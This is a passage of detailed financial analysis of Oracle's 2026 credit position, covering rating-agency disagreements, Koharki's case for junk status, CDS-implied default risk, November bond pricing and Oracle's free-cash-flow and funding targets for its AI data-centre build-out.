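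S&P's treatment of leases is less clear. PPC Land writes that S&P added $260 billion of future lease commitments and $13 billion of purchase obligations to Oracle's debt. Adding them in full would put the ratio of debt to EBITDA above 10 on any of the EBITDA figures in the table, but S&P's ratio for May was 3.6. S&P must therefore count most of them some other way, perhaps only as each lease begins.

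The agencies disagree mostly about how long to wait for Oracle to generate cash. S&P and Fitch both expect it to do so by fiscal 2029, but Fitch gives most weight to the contracts that should produce that cash, while S&P gives more weight to Oracle's move away from software. Moody's shares S&P's concerns but has so far expressed them through its outlook. In practice, its Baa2 rating with a negative outlook is less than a full notch above BBB- with a stable one.

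The agencies also judged Oracle at different times. When S&P downgraded Oracle in July, the company had not yet sold most of the shares planned under its $20 billion programme. Moody's and Fitch assessed Oracle in November, when it was about to sell $10 billion of new shares. It sold them at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the sale.

### Koharki's case for junk

Kevin Koharki, the Purdue accounting professor, thinks all three ratings are too high. He cites S&P's own forecasts, which he says show Oracle's revenue rising 239% and its debt rising 412% from 2022 to 2028. Free cash flow falls 32% over the same period and is negative from 2025 to 2027.

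By his figures, revenue would be 3.4 times its 2022 level and debt 5.1 times, so Oracle would owe about 50% more for each dollar of sales. If the 32% fall compares 2022 with 2028, each dollar of sales would also produce only about a fifth as much free cash as in 2022, leaving very little to repay lenders.

Koharki's figures also partly favour Oracle, because he says cash flow rises by 400% to 450%, about as fast as the debt. He presumably means cash flow before capital expenditure, since free cash flow falls. If so, Oracle's debt would be no larger relative to its operating cash flow in 2028 than it was in 2022. But nearly all of this cash goes back into chips and data centres. Whether Oracle deserves investment grade then depends on whether it can stop spending at this rate, and on how much the data centres earn after it does.

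Measuring the growth in debt from 2022 makes AI look responsible for more of it than it was. Oracle's fiscal 2022 ended on 31 May, just before it closed its purchase of Cerner, a medical-records company, so some of the 412% comes from that deal. That debt matters just as much to lenders, but it isn't evidence about the risks of renting out GPUs.

Koharki also sees a contradiction in S&P's view of the business. He asks why S&P expects so much growth in revenue and profit through 2028 if AI infrastructure has "no moat" and an uncertain path to profit. The revenue forecast is fairly well supported, because customers have already signed contracts. In its annual report Oracle expected to recognise 46% of its $638 billion of contracted revenue, or about $293 billion, within three years. The lack of a moat would hurt Oracle when contracts come up for renewal and customers can go elsewhere, but for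 most of these contracts that is after 2028. Koharki's objection is stronger for profit, because the contracts fix what Oracle will charge but not its costs.

### Must interest rates fall for S&P's forecast to work?

Koharki reports that S&P forecasts a 412% rise in Oracle's debt but only a 271% rise in its interest costs. He argues that this can happen only if Oracle's interest rates fall substantially, which makes no sense for a borrower whose finances are getting worse.

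The two percentages imply that interest per dollar of debt falls by 28% between 2022 and 2028. A company that paid 4% in 2022 would pay 2.9% in 2028. But Oracle's rates have been rising. The fixed-rate notes it sold in February 2026 pay between 4.55% and 6.85%, and even the lowest rate on November's notes is higher than that. Koharki is right that nobody should forecast falling rates for Oracle, but interest can grow more slowly than debt for other reasons, and Oracle's latest accounts show at least three.

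**Leases counted as debt.** An agency that treats leases as debt adds a liability when each lease begins. American accounting rules count the interest built into an operating lease as an operating expense, along with the rest of the rent, so the lease raises the agency's debt figure but not reported interest expense. If operating leases made up 28% of Oracle's debt in 2028 and almost none of it in 2022, they would explain the whole gap with no change in interest rates. They already made up 18% of Oracle's borrowings and leases in May 2026, before most of the $260 billion of future rent had reached the balance sheet. Nearly four fifths of the leases Oracle added in fiscal 2026, by value, were operating leases.

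This explanation works only if the interest figures exclude lease interest. If S&P added it back, leases would explain much less. Koharki doesn't define either figure, so an outsider can't tell whether S&P did.

When a company borrows to build something, it capitalises the interest paid during construction, which means adding it to the cost of the asset, and the expense appears years later as depreciation. Oracle's assets under construction grew from $16.5 billion to $40.0 billion in fiscal 2026. Applying the rates listed in the annual report to each loan for the months it was outstanding, and adding interest on finance leases, gives roughly $5.3 billion of interest for the year. Oracle reported $4.6 billion. The estimate is rough, but capitalised interest is the most likely reason for the $0.7 billion difference, which is about 13% of the estimated total.

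Oracle's average interest rate stayed close to 4% in fiscal 2026. Koharki's reasoning implies that it fell, because year-end debt rose 40% while interest expense rose 29%. But year-end debt is a total on one day, and interest builds up over twelve months. The $25 billion Oracle borrowed in February counts in full in the May balance but added only about four months of interest. Average debt over the year rose only about 24%, from roughly $90 billion to $111 billion.

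S&P's forecast therefore doesn't require Oracle's interest rates to fall, because operating leases could account for the entire gap. If Oracle also kept capitalising about 13% of its interest, its average rate could rise by around 15%, say from 4% to 4.6%. Koharki's two numbers most likely don't match because they measure different things. The rest of his case doesn't depend on this point. Oracle would still have far more debt per dollar of revenue, and its free cash flow would stay negative for years.

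### What investors think

Other sceptics question the assumptions behind S&P's arithmetic more than the arithmetic itself. Alex Haissl, who heads software and cloud research at the brokerage Rothschild & Co Redburn, told Ranganathan that the market still assumes Oracle's data centres will open on time and earn the expected revenue and profit. He is "much more cautious about the economics" and recommends selling the shares. A sell recommendation concerns the share price, and a company's shares can do badly even if it repays every lender in full. Still, the ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch all depend on the same data centres opening and making money.

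Colby Stilson, who runs fixed income at the investment firm Brown Advisory, is wary of an investment case built on future revenue, especially from customers that are risky themselves or don't generate free cash. Fitch's argument depends on that revenue. The asset manager Algebris argued in June that the spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were aggressive but defensible because those companies, unlike Oracle, had started this round of spending with leverage below 1.

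JPMorgan's credit analysts lowered their recommendation on Oracle's debt from overweight to neutral in October 2025, according to *JPMorgan downgrades Oracle's credit rating to Neutral on AI expansion costs* (2025), because Oracle needed a lot of capital and had said little about how it would raise it. (Despite the headline, this was a recommendation to bond buyers, not a credit rating.) Oracle partly addressed the lack of detail with its funding plan in February, but then raised its spending again in June.

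Bondholders tend to base their view of Oracle on its behaviour. David Brown, a senior portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, accepted in Ranganathan's article that Oracle has the most strained balance sheet in the sector, but believed it was "committed to investment-grade ratings and will manage their liabilities accordingly." Neuberger owns Oracle bonds and so benefits if others agree with him. However, the November share sale supports his view, because Oracle increased its share count by about 3%, at well below the market price, to raise the money.

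The sale doesn't show how far Oracle would go to protect its rating. It raised $9.9 billion after costs, while S&P forecasts a deficit of nearly $42 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, and Oracle sold $10 billion of new debt alongside it. A much further fall in the share price would be a harder test of Brown's argument, as would Oracle having to turn down contracts to protect the rating.

### Will a second agency follow S&P?

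Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, saw a risk that a second agency would join S&P in giving Oracle a "low BBB" rating, "maybe even by calendar year-end", in a podcast that Ranganathan quoted on 4 August. She considered a fall to junk a medium-term risk, not an immediate one.

There had been no second cut by 5 December 2026. Moody's and Fitch could have acted in November, when they rated the new notes, but neither appears to have changed its rating or outlook since. Moody's is still more likely to cut, because its outlook has been negative since July 2025 and Oracle can't quickly fix the problems Moody's cited in November. Fitch would probably change its outlook to negative before cutting. A one-notch cut by Moody's would still leave Oracle investment grade.

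## How the bond market prices Oracle's debt

Bond investors treat Oracle as a junk borrower, even though S&P, Moody's and Fitch still rate it investment grade. On 4 December 2026 the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose to a record 384.87 basis points a year, or about $385,000 for every $10 million of debt, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarises a Reuters report. That price overstates how likely investors think a default is, because they also charge for other things.

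### What yields, spreads and CDS prices measure

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it falls due, provided the borrower pays in full. The interest payments are fixed, so the yield rises when the price falls. In September 2025, for example, Oracle sold ten-year notes that pay 5.2% a year. By November 2026, new Oracle notes of similar length paid 8%, so buyers would no longer pay full price for the old ones. At a yield of 8%, an old note with a face value of $100 was worth about $82.

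Yields also move with general interest rates. To isolate the part that reflects the borrower's credit risk, investors subtract the yield on a US government bond (a Treasury) of the same maturity. The difference is called the credit spread. Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) gives these figures for the notes the company sold on 24 September 2025. The five-year notes yielded 4.464% and the matching Treasury 3.714%, so lenders wanted a spread of 0.75 percentage points (75 basis points) a year to lend to Oracle instead of the US government.

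A credit default swap (CDS) isolates the same risk more directly. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if Oracle defaults. Investors usually quote the price of a five-year contract. Dealers trade these contracts privately, not on an exchange, so data providers can publish slightly different prices for the same day.

### The weeks around the downgrade

Credit investors were worried about Oracle well before S&P cut its rating, and they learned little from the downgrade. Zhao (2026), in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, cites figures from the data provider ICE that put the price of Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS) at 198.18 basis points on 27 March. The price closed at 198.23 on 17 July, eight days after the downgrade. It had risen by about 10 basis points that day, so it must have been near 188 the day before. This means that a week after the downgrade, insuring Oracle's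 debt cost slightly less than it had in March.

The rise on 17 July had at least one cause unrelated to S&P. Technology shares fell that day after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, and Zhao reports fears that the model would take business from OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer.

Most of the fall in Oracle's share price also came before the downgrade. By 7 July the shares had dropped on 18 of the previous 22 trading days. They rose 2.7% on 9 July, the day of the cut, and then fell nearly 6% on 16 July to $124.21. These moves are weak evidence of relief at S&P's decision or a delayed reaction to it, because the shares were moving by several per cent on days with no news about the rating.

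Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5% in mid-July. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that this was well above the average for BBB bonds and closer to the BB range, which is junk. George Catrambone, head of fixed income at the asset manager DWS Americas, attributed the gap to uncertainty about whether AI revenue would justify the debt.

By 4 August Ranganathan was reporting yields of 7% to 8% and a CDS price that had recently reached 215 basis points, an 18-year high, compared with around 80 for Oracle's peers. Comparing those yields with earlier ones probably overstates the rise, because the August range seems to cover bonds of several maturities and longer bonds usually yield more. CDS prices had risen by only about 17 basis points since 17 July. The shares were at $129, slightly above their 16 July level, so shareholders had become a little more hopeful while lenders had become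 less so.

### From 215 to 385 basis points

The larger rise came in the autumn. Oracle's CDS price reached a record of about 320 basis points in early October, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence data cited by the Chinese financial site JRJ in *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026). JRJ described that price as typical for a company rated BB or B.

Reports differ on the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default on 25 November. East Money's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives 356 basis points, while Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (2026) gives 377 and says the price had risen 73% in three months, which implies about 218 in late August. For 4 December, East Money's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换利差升至历史新高* (2026) gives 384.87, the same figure as BriefTea, and names Markit as the data provider.

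| Date in 2026 | Price of a five-year Oracle CDS, in basis points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 198 | Zhao |
| 17 July | 198 | Zhao |
| Shortly before 4 August | 215 | Ranganathan |
| Late August | about 218 | Worked out from Duprey |
| Early October | about 320 | JRJ |
| 25 November | 356 or 377 | East Money, Duprey |
| 4 December | 385 | BriefTea, East Money |

These figures come from several data providers, so a difference of 10 or 20 basis points between two rows may not reflect a real change in price. Markit's price rose by 21.27 basis points on 4 December, so it was about 364 the day before. The 377 reported for 25 November therefore probably came from a different provider. But the price nearly doubled after July, which is too large a change for differences between providers to explain.

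The agencies did not change their ratings through the autumn, so the gap between those ratings and the market's pricing of Oracle's debt was much wider in December than on the day of the downgrade. Duprey cites *International Financing Review*, a trade publication, which found that credit default swap (CDS) prices for both Oracle and SpaceX implied ratings deep in junk.

The jump on 4 December followed reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's shares fell 7.8%, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%. If those were the 2031 notes that Oracle had sold on 2 November at 7.45%, their buyers had lost about 4% in a month.

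### What Oracle had to pay in November

Oracle's sale of $10 billion in bonds on 2 November 2026 is the strongest evidence of the rates lenders demand. Investors committed money at those rates, whereas CDS prices and quoted yields can be based on little trading. Oracle sold the bonds in five parts, and the table compares the terms EconoTimes reported with the yields on notes of similar maturity from September 2025.

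| Notes due | Amount, billions of dollars | Interest rate, November 2026 | Yield on similar notes, September 2025 | Increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.00 | 7.000% | None sold | |
| 2031 | 1.75 | 7.450% | 4.464% | 2.99 |
| 2033 | 2.25 | 7.850% | 4.806% | 3.04 |
| 2037 | 2.50 | 8.000% | 5.202% | 2.80 |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 8.650% | 5.879% | 2.77 |

The new debt has an average interest rate of about 7.8%, weighted by the size of each part, and the interest comes to roughly $777 million a year. That equals 17% of Oracle's interest expense for fiscal 2026, although the new debt is less than 8% of what Oracle owed at the end of that year. The four longer-term parts will cost $637 million a year, compared with $404 million at the interest rates of September 2025.

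Oracle pays these rates only on new borrowing, so they raise its costs gradually, as old bonds fall due.

Some of the increase since 2025 could come from higher Treasury yields rather than from Oracle itself. The spread over Treasuries helps to separate the two, and on the twenty-year notes it was 115 basis points in September 2025. In November 2026 the banks running the sale first offered twenty-year notes at a spread of about 360 basis points, JRJ reported, citing a person familiar with the matter.

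That opening offer is probably higher than the final spread, because banks usually start with a generous rate to attract orders and lower it if enough buyers turn up. Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL) announces USD-denominated eight-parter, according to Bloomberg* lists an opening offer of about 200 basis points on the twenty-year notes of February 2026, which Oracle sold at 170. The same proportional cut in November would have given a final spread of about 306 basis points. If the final spread was between 306 and 360, Oracle's wider credit spread accounts for roughly 70% to 90% of the rise in its twenty-year borrowing cost, and higher Treasury yields account for the rest.

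The spread therefore grew to about three times its former size over a period in which one agency took one notch off Oracle's rating.

Oracle offered 40-year notes in September 2025 and February 2026, but its longest notes in November ran for 20 years. Lenders may have been unwilling to commit for longer, or Oracle may not have wanted to pay such rates until the 2060s. The banks had also marketed two-year notes, but the final terms didn't include them.

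Shareholders responded well to the sale after a nervous first day, and Oracle's shares rose 6% on 3 November (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*). By 28 November, the shares had fallen 26% over the previous month, according to Duprey.

### Turning a CDS price into a chance of default

A CDS price implies a probability of default, in the way that betting odds imply a probability of winning. Take the August price of 215 basis points. Someone who sells insurance on $100 of Oracle debt collects $2.15 a year. If Oracle defaults, its lenders will still recover something, and the usual assumption is 40 cents on the dollar, so the seller has to pay out $60. The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default, multiplied by $60, equals $2.15. That makes the chance about 3.6% a year:

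*yearly default risk = CDS price ÷ (1 − recovery rate) = 2.15% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3.6%*

Five years at 3.6% would add up to 18%, but a company that has already defaulted can't do so again, so the true total is a little lower. The standard formula is

*default risk over T years = 1 − e^(−yearly risk × T)*

and for five years it gives about 16%. The December price of 385 basis points implies 6.4% a year and 27% over five years. The same method gives about 66% for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power and whose CDS price was 13.14%. Duprey reports 68%, so the simple formula comes close to the published figure.

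The higher the assumed recovery, the higher the implied chance of default, because each default costs the seller less and the same fee therefore covers more of them. If lenders expected to recover 60 cents on the dollar from Oracle, the December price would imply a 38% chance of default over five years. If they expected only 20 cents, it would imply 21%. Oracle's established software business would still be worth a good deal to its lenders in a default, which supports assuming a high recovery. But lenders to the data centres may have first claim on some of the assets, which would leave less for everyone else.

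### Why 27% is too high

Historical default rates are far lower than the CDS formula suggests. S&P's default studies, which go back to 1981, show that around 2% to 3% of companies rated BBB- default within five years, compared with around 6% of those rated BB and around 16% of those in the B category. Taken literally, the December price implies that Oracle is more likely to default than a typical B-rated company, even though S&P rates Oracle at least five notches higher.

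Comparison with Oracle's peers shows that CDS prices, read literally, overstate the risk of default. A price of 80 basis points implies a default risk of about 6% over five years. But fewer than 1% of companies rated as highly as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have defaulted within five years, so almost none of the 80 basis points can be payment for expected losses.

Sellers of default protection charge more than they expect to pay out, and most of the difference is a risk premium. Defaults come in clusters, usually during recessions, when investors are losing money elsewhere and can least afford further losses. An investor who only broke even on average would have no reason to take that risk. Sellers also charge extra for holding a contract that may be hard to sell quickly.

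One rough correction is to subtract the peers' 80 basis points from Oracle's 385. The remaining 305 basis points imply a 22% risk of default over five years. That is probably still too high, because investors tend to demand a larger premium from riskier borrowers, and because the peers' figure is from August and may have risen since.

Comparing Oracle with companies at a similar price works better, since their prices also include a risk premium. If 320 basis points is normal for a company rated BB or B, as JRJ reported, then past default rates for those two ratings suggest a five-year default risk between 6% and 16%. The price has risen since October, so the upper part of that range now seems more likely. Even 6% is at least twice the historical rate for BBB-.

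That estimate assumes that investors charge Oracle more only because they think it riskier than other companies. There are other possible reasons.

### Too many Oracle bonds?

Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's main index of US investment-grade corporate debt in July. Zhao calls it the largest borrower in the index outside finance, while The Next Web ranks it second, behind Amazon. Many bond funds limit how much they will lend to any one company, however safe it looks. Once these funds reach their limits, the company has to offer a higher yield to attract other buyers, even if nobody thinks it has become more likely to default.

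The amount of debt Oracle has is a weak explanation by itself for the high price of insuring it. Amazon has about as much debt in the index as Oracle, or more, but investors pay a fraction of the price to insure the debt of Amazon and Oracle's other peers. Size matters more when a borrower's credit is already in doubt, because fund managers set lower limits on how much of a weaker company's debt they can hold.

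Investors may also have held off buying Oracle's bonds because they expected it to sell more soon at a better rate. On 28 October, Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money in the markets through fiscal 2030, apart from replacing old debt. It raised the whole amount within a week. If fear of new bonds had been the main reason for the wide spread, the spread should have narrowed afterwards, but Oracle's CDS price set new records in late November and December. Investors may not believe the limit, though, since Oracle had said in February that it expected to sell no more bonds in 2026.

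Other technology companies were borrowing heavily too. Microsoft sold $25 billion of notes on 29 October, four days before Oracle's sale. It was Microsoft's first major US bond sale since 2017, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026). Investors wanting to lend to a company building AI data centres could therefore choose an AAA borrower that week. Such competition pushes up yields for every borrower in the sector, but it doesn't explain why Oracle's CDS price was already more than two and a half times that of its peers in August.

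### Using Oracle to bet against AI

Some buyers of Oracle CDS may mainly want protection against a slump in AI spending. A bank that has lent to several data-centre builders, for example, can't easily insure each loan, but it can buy CDS on a large company that would suffer in the same slump. JRJ describes Oracle as the gauge investors use to bet on the risk of AI debt. Such demand raises the price of Oracle CDS even if the buyers have no particular view of Oracle's accounts.

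SpaceX's CDS price partly supports this account. In its first quarterly report after going public, SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash, more than its total liabilities. Oracle had $36.4 billion in cash at the end of August. Investors still charged 296 basis points to insure SpaceX's debt on 25 November. That price is hard to explain from SpaceX's balance sheet alone, and general worry about AI spending probably accounts for part of it. Oracle's price presumably includes a similar amount for the same reason.

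If hedging alone had driven up CDS prices, they would have risen much more than bond yields, because buying insurance against an AI slump doesn't directly change what a pension fund demands for lending Oracle money for twenty years. But in November, ordinary lenders demanded close to three percentage points more on five-year notes than they had fourteen months earlier. The two markets influence each other, because an investor can take on Oracle's risk either by buying its bonds or by selling insurance on them. When hedgers push up the price of insurance, selling it becomes more attractive, and bond yields have to rise to compete. Hedging could therefore have raised the rates Oracle paid in November somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

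Catrambone's explanation in July, uncertainty about AI revenue, fits the later evidence better than any of these. Oracle's CDS price jumped in December on news about revenue at OpenAI, its largest customer. That revenue directly affects whether OpenAI can pay Oracle. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer and chair of the authority that invests its public employees' pensions, told Ranganathan that Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had successfully "bet the company" a few times, but that this was always uncomfortable for bondholders. Even a lender who expects the AI bet to succeed can reasonably ask for 8%, since most of the gain would go to shareholders.

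## Oracle's case that the expansion will pay for itself

Oracle's management says the heavy spending is temporary and that revenue from contracts customers have already signed will repay it. It made this case most fully at an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October 2026, when it told lenders when the cash deficits would end and how much more money it would raise before then. Five days later it sought to raise the whole amount in the markets.

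### The October targets

Oracle expects capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to ease in fiscal 2029, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service 财联社. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and to reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer since April, said that from then on Oracle would pay for its growth out of its own cash, and that its net debt, meaning debt minus cash, would be below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA.

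Oracle (2026) is targeting at least $225 billion in revenue for fiscal 2030, more than three times its fiscal 2026 revenue. It also expects an operating margin of at least 40% on its own adjusted measure, which excludes stock-based pay and some other costs.

The cash-flow target surprised investors. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reports that analysts had expected free cash flow to be negative even in fiscal 2029. Oracle's shares rose by as much as 14% during the day and closed 10.7% higher, at $144.54.

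The revenue target was a year old. Fortune's *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand* (2025) reported the same $225 billion in October 2025, and some analysts had expected Oracle to raise it this time. Oracle now expects to invest far more than it planned a year ago for the same minimum revenue. Higher component prices explain some of this. Another likely reason is that some customers now supply their own chips, so Oracle can't charge them for that equipment.

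### From minus $23.7 billion to plus $30 billion

Oracle's free cash flow has to improve by $53.7 billion in three years. The table shows the company's targets alongside the yearly cloud infrastructure revenue it projected in *Financial Analyst Meeting 2025* (2025). The total revenue for fiscal 2029 is Fitch's forecast.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2026, result | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 |
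|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 67.4 | at least 90 | | more than 180 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue (included above) | 18.1 | 34 | 77 | 129 |
| Capital expenditure | 55.7 | 90 to 95 | at or near the peak | lower |
| Cash from operations | 32.0 | | | 30 more than capital expenditure |
| Free cash flow | −23.7 | negative | positive in the second half | at least 30 |

Revenue is the best-supported part of the plan. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted revenue at the end of August and expects to recognise about half of it, roughly $330 billion, within three years (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). The 2025 plan calls for about $275 billion of cloud infrastructure revenue over the same period. The contracts include some software, but they still appear to cover most of what Oracle needs to sell, provided the customers can pay.

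Oracle also has to open the data centres on time. Maxson said the company would add seven gigawatts of capacity and have more than ten by the end of fiscal 2028. If the seven gigawatts are counted from the end of August, Oracle must average one gigawatt a quarter for seven quarters. That is almost a fifth more than the 0.85 gigawatts it delivered in the three months to August, which was almost triple the previous quarter's total.

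How far capital expenditure has to fall depends on how much cash each dollar of revenue produces. In fiscal 2026 Oracle's cash from operations equalled 47% of revenue, or 41% without customers' advance payments for equipment. The next table shows what Oracle would need to reach $30 billion of free cash flow on $180 billion of revenue.

| Capital expenditure in fiscal 2029, billions | Cash from operations needed, billions | Share of revenue |
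|---|---|---|
| 90 | 120 | 67% |
| 70 | 100 | 56% |
| 55 | 85 | 47% |
| 43 | 73 | 41% |

If Oracle turns revenue into operating cash at the rates it achieved in fiscal 2026, it could spend only $43 billion to $55 billion in fiscal 2029, roughly half of what it plans for fiscal 2027. Those rates could rise, though, because chips are the largest cost of AI computing and count as capital expenditure, not as an operating cost. Renting out more chips can therefore bring in more operating cash per dollar of revenue even if Oracle's profit margin falls. Either way, the target requires Oracle to slow its expansion, and it would be hard to meet if Oracle kept signing contracts for which it had to buy the equipment itself.

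To meet its margin target, Oracle would have to earn a good return on those chips. If cloud infrastructure made no profit in fiscal 2026, the rest of Oracle earned an adjusted operating margin of about 59%. The 2025 plan puts cloud infrastructure revenue at $166 billion in fiscal 2030. If the rest of Oracle still earns 59% that year, cloud infrastructure would have to earn about 33% for the whole company to reach 40%. A 33% margin is high for what S&P calls a "no moat business". If cloud infrastructure already made some profit in 2026, the rest of Oracle earned less than 59%, and if it keeps that lower margin, infrastructure would have to earn more than 33%.

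Oracle's debt target may be much less demanding if it excludes leases. In May 2026 Oracle's net debt (borrowings minus cash) was $98.2 billion, only 2.7 times EBITDA before stock pay and restructuring costs. If revenue reached $180 billion and EBITDA were half of that, a limit of 3.5 times EBITDA would allow $315 billion of net debt. The target is a real constraint only if it counts leases, because the ratio including them was already about 3.5 in May and many more leases are about to begin.

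### Buying the equipment late

On its December 2025 earnings call, transcribed in AllMind's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, Oracle addressed the worry that it pays for everything years before it earns anything. Management said that most of the company's capital expenditure goes on equipment that earns revenue. Landlords provide the land, buildings and power, and Oracle pays no rent until they hand over a finished data centre. Oracle buys the equipment very late in the process, so it can turn the cash into revenue quickly.

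The latest quarterly results partly support this. Oracle (2026) reported on 10 September that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to customers since the end of May. Its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 28%, from $5.8 billion in the previous quarter to $7.4 billion in the three months to August. Such growth is hard to achieve if equipment sits idle for long.

The annual accounts suggest a longer wait. Oracle's assets under construction rose by $23.5 billion during fiscal 2026, equal to 42% of its capital expenditure for the year. By the end of May, it had $40.0 billion of assets not yet in use. Some of that growth is normal when a company buys more each quarter, but $40.0 billion is more than eight months of capital expenditure at the fiscal 2026 rate.

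### Customers and suppliers who pay first

Oracle said at the investor day that three arrangements would reduce the cash it needs upfront. One of them is close to borrowing.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the equipment first | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayment | The customer gives Oracle the money, and Oracle buys the equipment | Oracle provides computing for which it has already received part of the cash |
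| Customer-supplied hardware | The customer buys the chips and Oracle installs them | Oracle charges for space, power and operation, but not for the chips |
| Vendor financing | The supplier delivers the equipment and waits for its money | Oracle pays the supplier, usually with interest |

In June Oracle put the first two at a combined $75 billion across its large AI contracts, more than its entire capital expenditure in fiscal 2026. It said most of the growth in its contracted revenue over the previous two quarters had come from these kinds of contracts. In September it said that because of how it had structured more than $30 billion of new AI contracts, they would not add to the money it had to raise.

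Prepayments and customer-supplied chips make lending to Oracle safer. If a customer fails after paying for the chips, Oracle loses much less money than if it had borrowed to buy them. Ehsan objects that these arrangements leave Oracle more dependent on a few large AI buyers. This is true of its future expansion, since fewer customers would pay in advance if demand cooled, but Oracle's risk is lower on data centres that customers have already equipped.

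Prepayments make today's cash flow look better at the expense of later years. If a customer prepays $25 billion towards a five-year contract, Oracle receives all of that cash at the start, then recognises $5 billion of it as revenue each year without receiving any more cash for that part. Oracle wants to reach $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, when it will be providing a good deal of computing that customers paid for in 2026 and 2027. New prepayments could fill the gap, but only if Oracle keeps signing new contracts.

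Prepayments already have a large effect on Oracle's cash flow. In the three months to August, Oracle's operations brought in $23 billion in cash, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Capital expenditure was $28.5 billion and free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the earnings call, puts capital expenditure after prepayments at $18 billion. Without the roughly $10 billion in prepayments, free cash flow would have been about minus $15 billion.

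Oracle expects the same kind of help for the whole of fiscal 2027, with its net outlay $20 billion to $25 billion below its planned capital expenditure. Customer prepayments account for only part of that gap. The rest comes from timing effects involving third-party manufacturers, according to Dolphin Research's summary of the June earnings call. Timing effects move cash from one period to another and don't reduce what Oracle finally pays.

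Dolphin Research adds that the $20 billion to $25 billion includes no vendor financing, so any credit from suppliers would be additional. Lenders have the most reason to watch this third arrangement. Oracle still owes the supplier, just as it would owe a bank, but American accounting rules generally treat later repayments to a seller as debt repayment rather than capital expenditure. Equipment that Oracle buys on long credit can therefore stay out of free cash flow, and heavy use of such credit would make the $30 billion target easier to reach without making Oracle richer.

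### The money Oracle raised in 2026

Oracle (2026) announced on 1 February that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, about half of it from shareholders. It planned "a single, one-time issuance" of bonds and did not expect to sell any more that year. The bonds sold easily the next day. Management said on the March earnings call that investors had ordered far more of the February securities than Oracle was selling (Moomoo, *Oracle Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Conference Call*). Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) already questioned whether $50 billion would be enough.

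In June Oracle said it would need about $40 billion in funding for fiscal 2027, including the share sale planned in February. Its shares fell 5.8% after the market closed, as The Star's *Oracle’s AI spending for 2026 exceeds forecast* (2026) reported.

Oracle sold the $20 billion of shares gradually, at market prices, between June and August. That left about $20 billion of the year's $40 billion still to raise. The October limit matched this amount, capping new financing through fiscal 2030 at $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt.

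On 2 November Oracle issued 86.2 million shares at $116 each, below the $130.67 closing price on the last trading day before the announcement. It also sold $10 billion of notes at interest rates of 7% and above.

| When, in 2026 | What Oracle sold | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| February | Bonds | 25.0 |
| February | Convertible preferred stock | 5.0 |
| June to August | Ordinary shares at market prices | 19.9 |
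| 2 November | Ordinary shares at $116 | 10.0 |
| 2 November | Notes | 10.0 |
| | **Total** | **69.9** |

Oracle thus raised about $20 billion more in calendar 2026 than the most it had planned in February. It kept its promise to raise about half of the money from shareholders. The mix has also moved in lenders' favour since the last fiscal year. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and only $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026, whereas three quarters of the money it has raised so far in fiscal 2027 is equity.

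### A four-year limit used up in five days

In *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, Ehsan (2026) treats the November share sale as a test of how reliable the promise was. Investors who bought shares on 28 October because they expected Oracle to raise little new money learned within a week that it was issuing 86 million more. Oracle filed for the sale 23 minutes after the brokerage Stephens upgraded the stock. The prospectus didn't tie the money to any data centre or contract, and Oracle may use it for capital expenditure, acquisitions, dividends or share buybacks.

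Oracle replies that it had already said when it would need the money. Maxson told investors on 28 October that Oracle still needed up to $20 billion for fiscal 2027 and would need no more after that in the current round of investment. Investors who believed her should have expected Oracle to use the whole allowance by May 2027. The $20 billion also matched what was left of the plan Oracle had announced in June.

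Oracle has the stronger argument about the amount. It never suggested that it would spread the $20 billion over four years, and raising the money early protects lenders if markets get worse, as they soon did. Its record on timing is poorer, because it said in February, March and June that it expected to issue no more bonds in calendar 2026, and it could have kept to that by waiting two months. It does not seem to have been short of cash, since it had $36.4 billion at the end of August. It evidently preferred certainty about its funding to keeping its word on the date, which is defensible but makes its next forecast of this kind harder to rely on.

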